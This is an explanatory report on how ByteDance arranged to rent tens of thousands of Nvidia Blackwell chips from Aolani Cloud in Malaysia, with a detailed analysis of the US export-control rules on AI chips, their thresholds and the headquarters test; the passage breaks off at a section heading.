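# How ByteDance could rent Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia under US export controls

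## The deal and the companies in it

ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of the video app TikTok, is one of China's largest developers of artificial intelligence. On 12 March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was arranging to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, a generation of powerful AI chips, and US export controls did not let ByteDance buy it. ByteDance was instead to rent computing power from Aolani Cloud, which would own the chips and run them in Malaysia. Until November 2026, when the United States began to require licences for large rentals of this kind, ByteDance could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy.

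### Renting a chip, and needing a licence to sell one

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together, and so does running a finished one for millions of users. Many of the companies that depend on these processors, called GPUs (graphics processing units), own few or none. They use rented compute, meaning computing power on chips that someone else owns and houses. US lawmakers call this remote access. The tenant's engineers log in over a network, send their programs and data to the machines, run the work and retrieve the result, which may be a new model or answers to users. The chips stay in their racks throughout. The tenant pays for time, and the owner handles electricity, cooling and repairs. Small tenants often share machines and pay by the hour, whereas a large developer may reserve a whole cluster (a group of machines wired together to work on one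 job) for months or years.

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent them out as one service among many. Aolani (2026) calls itself a neocloud. Neoclouds need a lot of capital early because they must pay for the chips before they can charge customers to use them.

The law treats selling such chips differently. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They restrict some exports from the US and also apply to many goods already abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026), administers them. Companies can ship most things to most places without asking BIS, but some combinations of item, destination, customer and use require a licence,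 which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. The licence requirement worked as a ban on Blackwell chips bound for China.

The resulting gap let Chinese companies rent time on Nvidia's best processors even though they could not lawfully buy them, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report of 2 December, calls overseas rental a "crucial workaround" for Chinese developers who wanted to train the most advanced models.

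Renting chips is different from smuggling them, which also happens through Southeast Asia. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a late-2025 report by The Information that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training its AI on thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from Southeast Asian data centres. Under the ByteDance plan, the chips would stay in Malaysia, in the open, and only data would cross the border.

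### From Nvidia to ByteDance

The Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani to deploy about 500 Blackwell computing systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in total, according to Tanna and Christy, who covered the story for Reuters the day it appeared. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. These central facts rest on the Journal's unnamed sources, described as people familiar with the matter, and Tanna and Christy cautioned in the first version of their story that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Nvidia and Aolani both responded, but neither denied the deal or confirmed its size in the statements the press quoted.

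The numbers of systems and chips, at least, are consistent. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the systems were GB200 NVL72 racks, cabinets that each link 72 Blackwell GPUs so tightly that software can treat them almost as one very large processor. Each rack holds 36 GB200 modules, and each module joins two B200 GPUs to one of Nvidia's general-purpose processors. The Journal's figure counts the B200s, and 500 racks of 72 make exactly 36,000. Tom's Hardware was also working from the Journal's report, so the match doesn't independently confirm the figures. If the total cost is $2.5 billion, each rack costs $5 million and each chip a little under $70,000, including its share of whatever else is in the rack.

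Nvidia designs the chips and sells them to its cloud partners, either directly or through a server manufacturer. Here the manufacturer was Aivres, whose links to the Chinese server maker Inspur matter for the rules on Chinese customers. The Standard's *Chinas ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips WSJ reports*, another version of the Reuters story, describes Aivres as a company that assembles servers around Nvidia's chips, and Aolani as the company that acquires them. Aolani would then own the racks and operate them in Malaysia, with ByteDance as a tenant.

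Aolani was young for such a role, having been set up in late 2023 by a group of investors that included the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures. The company gives Singapore as its headquarters, and according to The Decoder its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. Nvidia calls Aolani a tier-1 cloud partner, a status that Tom's Hardware says brings certification and priority access to new chips. This commercial status does not determine whether a given shipment needs a licence, a distinction Tom's Hardware also makes.

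The March 2026 plan expanded an existing relationship. Since February 2025, Aolani had been leasing servers in Malaysia to ByteDance that used Nvidia's H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. An Aolani spokesman told the Journal that the company was then operating about $100 million of hardware, and the new cluster would cost at least 25 times as much.

The Journal reported that ByteDance wanted the computing power for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand for AI from its customers around the world. The second purpose is plausible, since The Decoder, also citing the Journal, puts about a quarter of ByteDance's revenue outside China. It lists the chatbot Dola, the video creator Dreamina and the video-generation model Seedance among the company's AI products. Services like these need chips day and night to answer users' requests, a process called inference.

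The first purpose is less clear. "Research and development" could include training new models, the use that most worries US officials, as well as many smaller experiments. "Outside China" may describe the chips, the staff or both. ByteDance has sizeable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle that could have used the cluster, but an engineer in Beijing could in principle also have logged in, unless Aolani or ByteDance prevented it. ByteDance did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, so neither purpose comes from a public statement by the company.

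The Journal had earlier reported that ByteDance was also in talks about more than 7,000 B200s at a data centre in Indonesia, equal to about a hundred racks of the same type. ByteDance might also have been able to buy some Nvidia chips outright. Reuters had reported in February 2026 that the United States was willing to let it buy the H200, an older and weaker chip, but that Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed conditions for its use. The United States had made no such offer for Blackwell chips.

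### What Nvidia and Aolani said about compliance

Nvidia responded to the report by saying that the law was working as intended. A spokesperson told Reuters that "the export rules allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries", and that winning the business of such clouds would bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. The company also told Tom's Hardware that export controls had already given the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors, and that America must not repeat the mistake across the rest of Asia.

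The first of these statements covers where a cloud is located, in this case Malaysia, but not who rents it. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its field operations, finance and compliance teams evaluate and clear every cloud partner before it receives any products, including those that come through a server manufacturer. That check covers Aolani, but this statement also doesn't specify whether Nvidia reviewed Aolani's tenants or what it would have looked for.

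Aolani said it "adheres fully to all applicable export control regulations". The Decoder reports that it also said its customers do not own the chips or have any claims over them. If that is accurate, ByteDance was buying a service and had no title to the hardware, and much of the legal case for the deal depends on this. Aolani also told Reuters that it aimed to serve many companies across Asia and the world, which would make it a general provider and not an arm of one Chinese customer.

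The coverage includes no statement from BIS. Tom's Hardware says in a subheading that the bureau was "also on board", but the article quotes no BIS official and cites no BIS document. It supports only the weaker claim that exports of Nvidia's AI chips to Malaysia typically needed no licence. If no licence was needed, BIS had no application to approve, and its silence is not evidence that it reviewed the deal and accepted it.

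### What is not public

Nobody has explained publicly who was to pay for the cluster. A company with $100 million of hardware could not pay $2.5 billion from its own earnings. It might borrow against a tenant's promise to pay rent, take credit from a supplier, or ask the tenant for money in advance. Tom's Hardware reported that someone had already made initial payments, but found the source of the funds unclear. The source matters for more than business reasons because the more of the hardware a tenant pays for up front, the less it resembles an ordinary renter.

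The length of the contract is also unknown. If it covers most of the chips' useful life, rather than a few months, ByteDance would get nearly everything an owner gets except the right to move or sell the chips.

It is unclear whether ByteDance was to have the cluster to itself. Tom's Hardware inferred from the H100 lease that leasing to ByteDance was highly likely to be Aolani's main business. That inference looks somewhat weaker since September 2026, when Aolani announced that it would supply GPU capacity to FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses. Aolani could still reserve the 36,000 B200s for ByteDance and serve other customers from other clusters.

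### Aolani after March 2026

It is also not publicly known whether the cluster was ever finished. The closest thing to a sign of progress is a July announcement, Rafay Systems' *Aolani and Rafay Collaborate* (2026), that Rafay, a Californian software company, and Aolani were deploying Nvidia's data-centre software on GB200 NVL72 hardware, the type of rack that Tom's Hardware had described in March. Aolani therefore had, or was about to have, at least some of these racks. Mitchell (2026), in *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72*, explains that the software lets users set up their own machines and workspaces on demand and lets an operator divide shared hardware among several tenants. A cluster with a single tenant probably wouldn't need to divide its hardware this way. But Mitchell gives no number of racks and does not mention ByteDance, and these may not be the racks intended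 for ByteDance's cluster.

On 21 September 2026, Aolani (2026) announced a much larger expansion. Under an agreement with Nvidia, it expected to deploy 22,000 more GPUs in early 2027, at one site in Malaysia and another in the Philippines. The chips were to be Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of Blackwell. A week later YCO Cloud (2026), Aolani's partner in the Philippines, said the first phase there would have more than 10,000 chips, which leaves somewhat under 12,000 for Malaysia. The agreement also included what Aolani called a revenue-sharing and credit-support model, which affects how it pays for its growth.

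Nvidia had been offering similar terms to other small clouds. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) describes financial guarantees that help these companies borrow for expensive chips in return for a share of their future revenue. Nvidia confirms the revenue share on its company blog, saying that it earns the normal price of the product plus a share of the cloud's revenue from the capacity Nvidia has supported. If Aolani's agreement follows that pattern, Nvidia earns a share of the rent Aolani collects, on top of its profit from the sale. Nothing indicates that the agreement also covers the earlier cluster reported in March.

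Aolani said the new chips would bring its total deployment to more than 48,000 GPUs. Subtracting the 22,000 new chips leaves about 26,000 that it must already have installed or committed to, though it is unclear who uses them. That is fewer than the 36,000 B200s in the Journal's report, and the 26,000 would also have to include Aolani's older H100s. The new chips cannot make up the difference as described, because they are Blackwell Ultras, not B200s. ByteDance's cluster may have been smaller than planned, or only partly on order by September. Part of the plan may have moved to the newer chip, or Aolani may count its deployments in a way that leaves out part of the cluster. There is not enough public information to tell which explanation is correct.

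In October Aolani expanded its plans again, signing letters of intent for 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity at several sites in Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). Operations are due to begin in the second half of 2027. The new sites would raise Aolani's planned capacity in the country to as much as 580 megawatts, from about 80 committed in 2026.

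In September, Aolani reported a little over 100 megawatts for a little over 48,000 GPUs, or about two kilowatts per GPU including supporting equipment. At that rate, 500 megawatts would supply some 240,000 chips, more than six times the reported ByteDance cluster, although the true number would probably be lower because newer chips tend to draw more power. The 80 megawatts would supply about 38,000 chips. Malaysia would hold about that many if it had all 26,000 of the earlier chips and about 12,000 of the new ones, so the company's announcements are at least consistent. However, a letter of intent is usually a plan rather than a binding order, and Aolani described the future users only as global hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "AI-native" firms.

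In late November, TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the change in US law. The Malaysian share of the 22,000 chips was due only weeks later. By 2 December, AsiaOne reported, ByteDance was moving part of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. It had not decided how much to move because it was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new rules.

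## Which chips are controlled, and where they could be shipped

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends first on what the item is and where it is going. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and each entry has a code and the reasons for control. The exporter finds the entry that fits its product and then checks which destinations require a licence. The racks bound for Aolani in March 2026 were plainly controlled, but it was harder to tell whether shipping them to Malaysia required a licence, because the rules BIS enforced differed from the published ones.

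### How powerful the B200 is in legal terms

The EAR's entry for AI chips is 3A090, and its paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful of them. BIS measures their power as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip typically does half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones in the same time, because 16-bit numbers take more circuitry to multiply. Multiplying by the bit length makes the two rates comparable. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest TPP counts.

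A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second reaches this threshold. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is also covered if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This second test stops designers from avoiding the control with small, fast chips that a customer could combine in large numbers.

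The TPP of a B200 can be calculated from Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia's DGX B200 server contains eight of the chips, and the company gives its 8-bit speed as 72 petaflops, or 72,000 trillion operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications because a fixed share of the numbers are zeros. The EAR count only dense operations, in which nothing is skipped. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2025) distinguishes the two speeds. The dense speed is half the sparse one, or 36 petaflops for the server and 4,500 trillion operations a second for each chip. Multiplying 4,500 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 36,000.

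The TPP is also 36,000 when calculated at 16 or 4 bits. Reference tables by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, list the B200 in this kind of eight-chip server at 2,250 trillion dense operations a second at 16 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. For the B200 in general, Lockwood gives a higher 8-bit speed of 5,000 trillion, which would make the TPP 40,000. That figure is probably the better one for the GB200 racks reported in Malaysia, because the chips in those racks can draw more power.

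Either way, the B200's TPP is 7.5 to 8.3 times the threshold. Using the sparse figure by mistake would give 72,000 and lead to the same legal conclusion. The H100s that Aolani was already leasing to ByteDance have a TPP of about 15,800, so they were also 3A090.a chips.

The controls also cover larger machines that contain the chips, such as a complete rack of 72 B200s. A parallel entry, 4A090.a, covers computers, assemblies and components that contain any chip meeting the 3A090.a limits. Some servers belong under other entries because of features such as encryption, so BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs for machines with advanced chips to nine of those entries.

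### Why US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia is an American company, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of its advanced chips, and other firms assemble the servers in several countries. A rack of these servers could reach Malaysia without entering the United States, but US law can still apply to it under BIS's foreign direct product rule.

Under this rule, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology. Chip designers rely on American design software, and factories such as TSMC's use American machines to deposit and etch the layers of a chip. So almost every advanced AI chip meets this part of the test, whether or not its designer is American.

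The item must also be going to a destination the rule covers, and the sender must know this or have reason to know it, which counts as knowledge under the EAR. Assembly in a third country makes little difference, because the rule extends to chips that will be built into a computer or other listed equipment bound for a covered destination. For example, the rule can still apply to a B200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a server company fits into a rack in Mexico.

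An item subject to the EAR remains subject to them when it is moved or resold abroad. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its end user or end use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Both can need a licence, just as an export from the United States can. The lawful shipment of a rack to Malaysia would therefore not by itself allow its owner to resell it to a buyer in China.

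### The widening list of destinations

BIS first imposed controls on these chips in October 2022, when it required a licence to send them to China or to certain companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties subject to special restrictions. BIS later said it had been concerned that China would use them to modernise its military, design and test weapons, and run mass surveillance. The original entry covered only chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections for the Chinese market. In October 2023 BIS replaced the entry with simpler paragraphs, including the present 3A090.a, under which connection speed no longer matters.

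BIS extended the list of destinations at the same time. The EAR group countries by the concerns they raise, with Country Group D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in all three. From October 2023, exporting a 3A090.a chip to any country in these groups required a licence, except for a few close partners that BIS also lists in more favourable groups. This added the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where companies were planning very large data centres. BIS also began to require a licence to ship these chips to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever they took delivery.

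In Southeast Asia, the groups included Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar, but not Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or the Philippines. A company could ship B200s to the Malaysian state of Johor without a licence but would have needed one to ship them to Ho Chi Minh City. The same Chinese customer, however, could have rented the chips over a network from either place.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have closed this gap. Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips out of a few countries, but BIS now wanted to control where anyone could build the very large clusters that train the most advanced models. It gave diversion as one reason, citing public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. The rule required a licence to send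 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world, then eased the requirement according to destination. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally keep buying chips without a licence for sites in those countries if they certified that they met certain conditions. The strict rules for China and the other D:5 countries did not change. All other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, came under quotas.

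A ByteDance cluster of the size reported in March 2026 would have exceeded Malaysia's initial national limit on its own. At 36,000 to 40,000 TPP each, its 36,000 B200s come to between 1.3 and 1.44 billion TPP. An exception for small orders allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year, enough for about ten of the cluster's 500 racks. Above that, BIS would have counted licensed chips against a national limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to some 20,000 to 22,000 B200s for all ordinary buyers in Malaysia together. If Malaysia had given the United States satisfactory security assurances, BIS could have doubled the limit, and the cluster would then have used more than 80 per cent of it.

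A company that wanted to build something larger could apply to become a national validated end user, which meant passing a detailed security review in return for its own quota. In the first quarter of 2026 that quota would have been about 1.9 billion TPP per country, enough for the whole cluster. BIS had set these company quotas roughly a year, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. The owner of the chips had to apply, so the applicant would have been Aolani, not ByteDance. But BIS recognised in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that one party may own the chips while others guard or use them. An owner that could not vouch for every part of the operation had to identify the other companies involved in running the data centre, and BIS could ask those companies for written assurances. Officials could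 therefore have asked who the tenant was before any racks arrived.

### A rule in print but not in force

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Trump administration abandoned it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told its staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalising the decision and, at some later date, a replacement rule.

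To repeal a regulation, BIS has to publish an amendment in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and it did not do so until 18 months after the press release. The worldwide requirement therefore stayed in the text of the EAR. But the law firm Baker McKenzie told clients in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) that, for compliance purposes, the announcement appeared to restore the earlier rules, which required licences for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

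There is little doubt that the unenforced wording required a licence for 3A090.a items worldwide, since BIS (2025) itself described it that way in a February 2025 correction. In January 2026, BIS amended the same section of the EAR to change its policy on sales to China. It rewrote a paragraph that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced but left the worldwide requirement unchanged. Anyone who read the regulations in March 2026 without knowing about the press release would have concluded that B200s needed a licence for Malaysia.

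Shipments to Malaysia without a licence thus rested partly on a promise not to enforce. The promise was probably safe to rely on, because a company accused of a violation could have cited a public instruction from the head of BIS, and courts are reluctant to punish people for doing what the responsible officials said they could do. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 BIS rule that removed the requirement, states that BIS never enforced it. Still, the promise was a less secure basis for a $2.5 billion cluster than an exemption, because the government can generally bring export cases for five years after a violation, and a later head of BIS could have withdrawn the instruction without changing the regulations.

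The half-repealed AI Diffusion Rule also left it unclear whether some of the racks were under US jurisdiction. Before January 2025, the foreign direct product rule for AI chips covered foreign-made items bound for countries in the same D:1, D:4 and D:5 groups, with a separate provision for companies headquartered in China. Under that wording, a rack built in Taiwan and shipped directly to a non-Chinese owner in Malaysia might not have been subject to the EAR through this rule, although it could have been for another reason, such as passing through the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the country groups with "worldwide". If BIS's promise covered that change too, some of the racks could have been outside US jurisdiction when they arrived, in which case the controls on later transfers that depend on that jurisdiction would not have applied to them.

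BIS's May 2025 announcement left it unclear which elements of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm calls it a major development that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November 2026 while rescinding most of the rest. In the meantime, a cautious company would have treated every B200 as subject to the EAR. Neither Nvidia nor Aolani suggested in its statements on the deal that the racks fell outside the rules.

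### A US draft and a Malaysian permit

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand, because officials suspected that smugglers were sending chips on to China from there. The draft would also have formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had not put any such rule into force by March 2026. When it began to require licences for Malaysia that November, it described this as an addition to the existing licence requirements.

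Malaysia acted more quickly. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or shipping them through it, would need a permit, effective immediately. Exporters had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry used a provision of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act that lets the government control goods not yet on its list of strategic items. It said the rule would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

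This permit covers chips that leave Malaysia. Under the plan the Journal reported, Aolani's racks would arrive in Malaysia and stay there, so Aolani did not need a permit to import them, switch them on or rent them to ByteDance. It would have needed one to move the racks to another country later. The permit requirement also made it harder to use the cluster as cover for smuggling.

### Licences for China that left out the B200

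Two months before the Journal's report, the United States relaxed its policy on selling AI chips to China itself. BIS published the change in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It had previously reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it expected to refuse them. It would now review applications for some chips case by case. Those chips still needed a licence, but applicants had a realistic chance of getting one.

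To qualify, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, and it often limits how fast a trained model can answer users. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's competing MI325X as examples of chips that would qualify. Judging by published specifications, BIS seems to have set the limits just above the MI325X.

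| Chip | TPP (limit: below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit: below 6,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 to 40,000 | about 8,000 |

The B200 exceeds both limits. Its TPP is nearly double the maximum. NVIDIA gives a bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second for the DGX B200, which has eight of the chips, so each chip has 8 terabytes a second, about a quarter over the limit. Applications to export B200s to China therefore still faced a presumption of denial, which is why the US offer to ByteDance in February 2026 covered H200s but not Blackwell chips.

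The new policy applied only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment before it left. The exporter had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, and that the total computing power shipped to China would not exceed half of what American customers had received of the same product. BIS kept the presumption of denial for companies headquartered in China that took delivery anywhere else. ByteDance therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in its own data centre near Beijing than for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia.

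The conditions most relevant to renting concern remote users. An applicant had to give BIS a list of everyone expected to rent the chips over a network who was located or ultimately headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The company receiving the chips needed procedures for screening customers to prevent military and intelligence users and other prohibited parties from logging in. If it rented out computing power, it also had to agree not to share the weights of models trained on the chips (the numerical values a model learns in training) with anyone not already disclosed to BIS, unless BIS gave permission. It also could not let prohibited parties use those models remotely.

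In January 2026 BIS already had a workable way to ask about tenants, but used it only as a condition of these licences. A Chinese cloud company that received H200s had to disclose its Chinese tenants through the exporter, while a company in Malaysia that received the much more powerful B200s without a licence had no equivalent list to file.

### A shipment to Malaysia in March 2026

When Aolani acquired its racks, Nvidia or the server maker Aivres would have classified them as controlled, under 4A090.a or a related entry. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore, where Aolani has its headquarters, was in the country groups for which BIS was then enforcing a licence requirement. The worldwide requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule still formally applied to Malaysia, but BIS had told its staff to ignore it. Malaysia itself required a permit only for chips leaving the country. The racks could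 therefore be shipped without a licence application, so BIS had no occasion to ask about ByteDance or attach conditions to the lease.

The date of each shipment mattered more than the date of the contract. Racks that reached Malaysia in spring or summer 2026 came in under these rules, while those that had not left by 19 November generally faced the new licence requirement for Malaysia. Even in March, the shipment needed no licence only if the company taking delivery did not count as Chinese under US law.

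## Who counts as a Chinese customer

US rules treated ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary as a Chinese company because its parent runs the business from Beijing. In March 2026 Nvidia and its partners could ship B200s to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, but anyone who sold them to the subsidiary needed one, and BIS reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial. The subsidiary was therefore unlikely to get the racks by ordering them itself instead of going through Aolani.

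### The headquarters test

The headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023 as § 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the EAR, closed off this route. Until then, BIS had controlled AI chips mainly by destination. It now also required a licence for chips going to uncontrolled countries if they were for any company that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in "either Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5", the group that includes China. The rule's own example is a cloud provider headquartered in China that takes delivery elsewhere, as ByteDance would for a data centre of its own in Malaysia.

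BIS said it was responding to credible public reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and were using and running data centres outside China that contained such chips. The headquarters test addressed the purchases, but it did not stop a Chinese company from using chips someone else owned, because BIS did not regard selling computing time as exporting a chip.

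A company counts as a Chinese customer if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in China. A Singapore subsidiary with a Singapore office and Singaporean directors still counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing, however many holding companies lie in between.

The rule's wording refers only to headquarters, so place of incorporation makes no difference. ByteDance counts as Chinese because its headquarters are in Beijing, even though ByteDance Ltd., the group's top company, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The parents of many Chinese technology businesses that have raised money from foreign investors are also incorporated there, so a test based on incorporation would have missed much of China's internet industry. Aolani has a Cayman holding company too, which has no bearing on whether it is Chinese. Its Singapore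 headquarters and lack of a known Chinese parent count in its favour.

The rule does not define "headquartered". The EAR put defined terms in quotation marks, and this word appears without them, so it presumably has its ordinary meaning, which is that a company is headquartered where its leaders run it. That meaning settles ByteDance's case, but it would be less helpful for a company that had moved its executives to Singapore and left most of its engineers and customers in China.

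### A year of doubt about enforcement

By March 2026, BIS had moved the rule for the most powerful AI chips, including the B200, from § 744.23 to § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). The AI Diffusion Rule had required a licence for these chips whoever the buyer was, so they no longer needed a separate provision for Chinese subsidiaries. The resulting § 744.23, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, applies the headquarters test only to less powerful AI chips and to high-bandwidth memory.

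When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters could not be sure whether this also suspended the headquarters test for B200s, because that test by then existed only as part of the worldwide license requirement. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes this ambiguity to the rollback.

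BIS resolved the question on 31 May 2026, eleven weeks after the Journal's report on ByteDance and Aolani. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that companies had asked whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips, and answers: "The answer is yes." BIS reasoned that its promise covered only what the AI Diffusion Rule had added. The requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies was older, so the promise applied only to sales to everyone else. A spokesperson told the press that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026).

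Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology policy towards China, disagreed, arguing that BIS had to issue the guidance because its own policy of non-enforcement had opened a gap. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy AI chips* reports a claim that Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through this gap. The article suggests that these purchases could explain a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. That is possible, but the rise does not show who the buyers were, and companies such as Aolani were buying chips for Malaysia without breaking this rule. Quartz, citing Reuters, leaves open whether Chinese companies had obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licences.

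BIS has the stronger legal argument. The EAR still contained the worldwide licence requirement, so a seller to a ByteDance subsidiary could only have relied on BIS's promise, and there were good reasons to doubt that the promise covered such a sale. Baker McKenzie had read it as leaving in place the requirement for companies headquartered in China. In January 2026 BIS also kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies taking delivery outside China, which would have made little sense if those companies no longer needed licences.

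McGuire's point is stronger as an account of what companies may have done. For a year BIS left exporters to work out from a press release which parts of a regulation it meant to enforce, and some may have chosen the reading that suited them. The guidance suggests that BIS thought so. In it, BIS tells genuine data-centre operators that "until further notice" they need not stop using, storing or servicing the chips they have, provided they otherwise comply with the EAR. Operators would need such an assurance if some of their chips had arrived without a required licence, because the EAR also restrict dealings in unlawfully exported goods. BIS also refers companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

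ByteDance's behaviour fits BIS's reading a little better than McGuire's. If its subsidiaries had been free to buy Blackwell chips from May 2025, ByteDance would have had less reason to arrange for Aolani, a small company, to buy 36,000 of them. This is weak evidence, since companies also rent to avoid paying for hardware up front, and a cautious buyer might not have relied on a doubtful exemption even if it existed.

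### The Entity List and its affiliates

The headquarters test is separate from the Entity List, which also restricts sales to Chinese companies but lists them by name. BIS adds a company to the list when it concludes that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. The entry specifies which goods need a licence, often everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary office computers. The headquarters test requires no such finding. It covers every company run from China, including those with no military connection, but only when they buy advanced chips and related items.

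ByteDance does not appear to have been on the Entity List when it arranged the Malaysian cluster. The US government was willing in February 2026 to let it buy H200s, which would be surprising for a listed company, although BIS can grant licences for those too. The headquarters test was therefore the main obstacle to a purchase. Because ByteDance was apparently unlisted, it could buy less sensitive American products fairly freely.

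Until 2025, adding a company to the Entity List generally did not restrict its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS had to list them one at a time, and a listed company could set up a new one faster than BIS could add it. In September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, usually called the affiliates rule, automatically extended the Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies. Holdings were added together, so two listed companies owning a quarter each were enough.

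BIS suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November 2025, after it had been in effect for six weeks, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. The rule was not in force in March 2026 and still was not in early December.

Neither the affiliates rule nor its suspension changed ByteDance's position. The rule concerned companies owned by listed firms, while ByteDance's subsidiaries came under the headquarters test because their parent is headquartered in China. Unlike the affiliates rule, the headquarters test has no fixed ownership percentage. Under § 744.23, majority ownership matters only after a company is found to need a licence. BIS then presumes that it will approve an application for a customer headquartered in the United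 States or certain partner countries, unless a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country owns a majority of that customer.

### Aivres and Inspur

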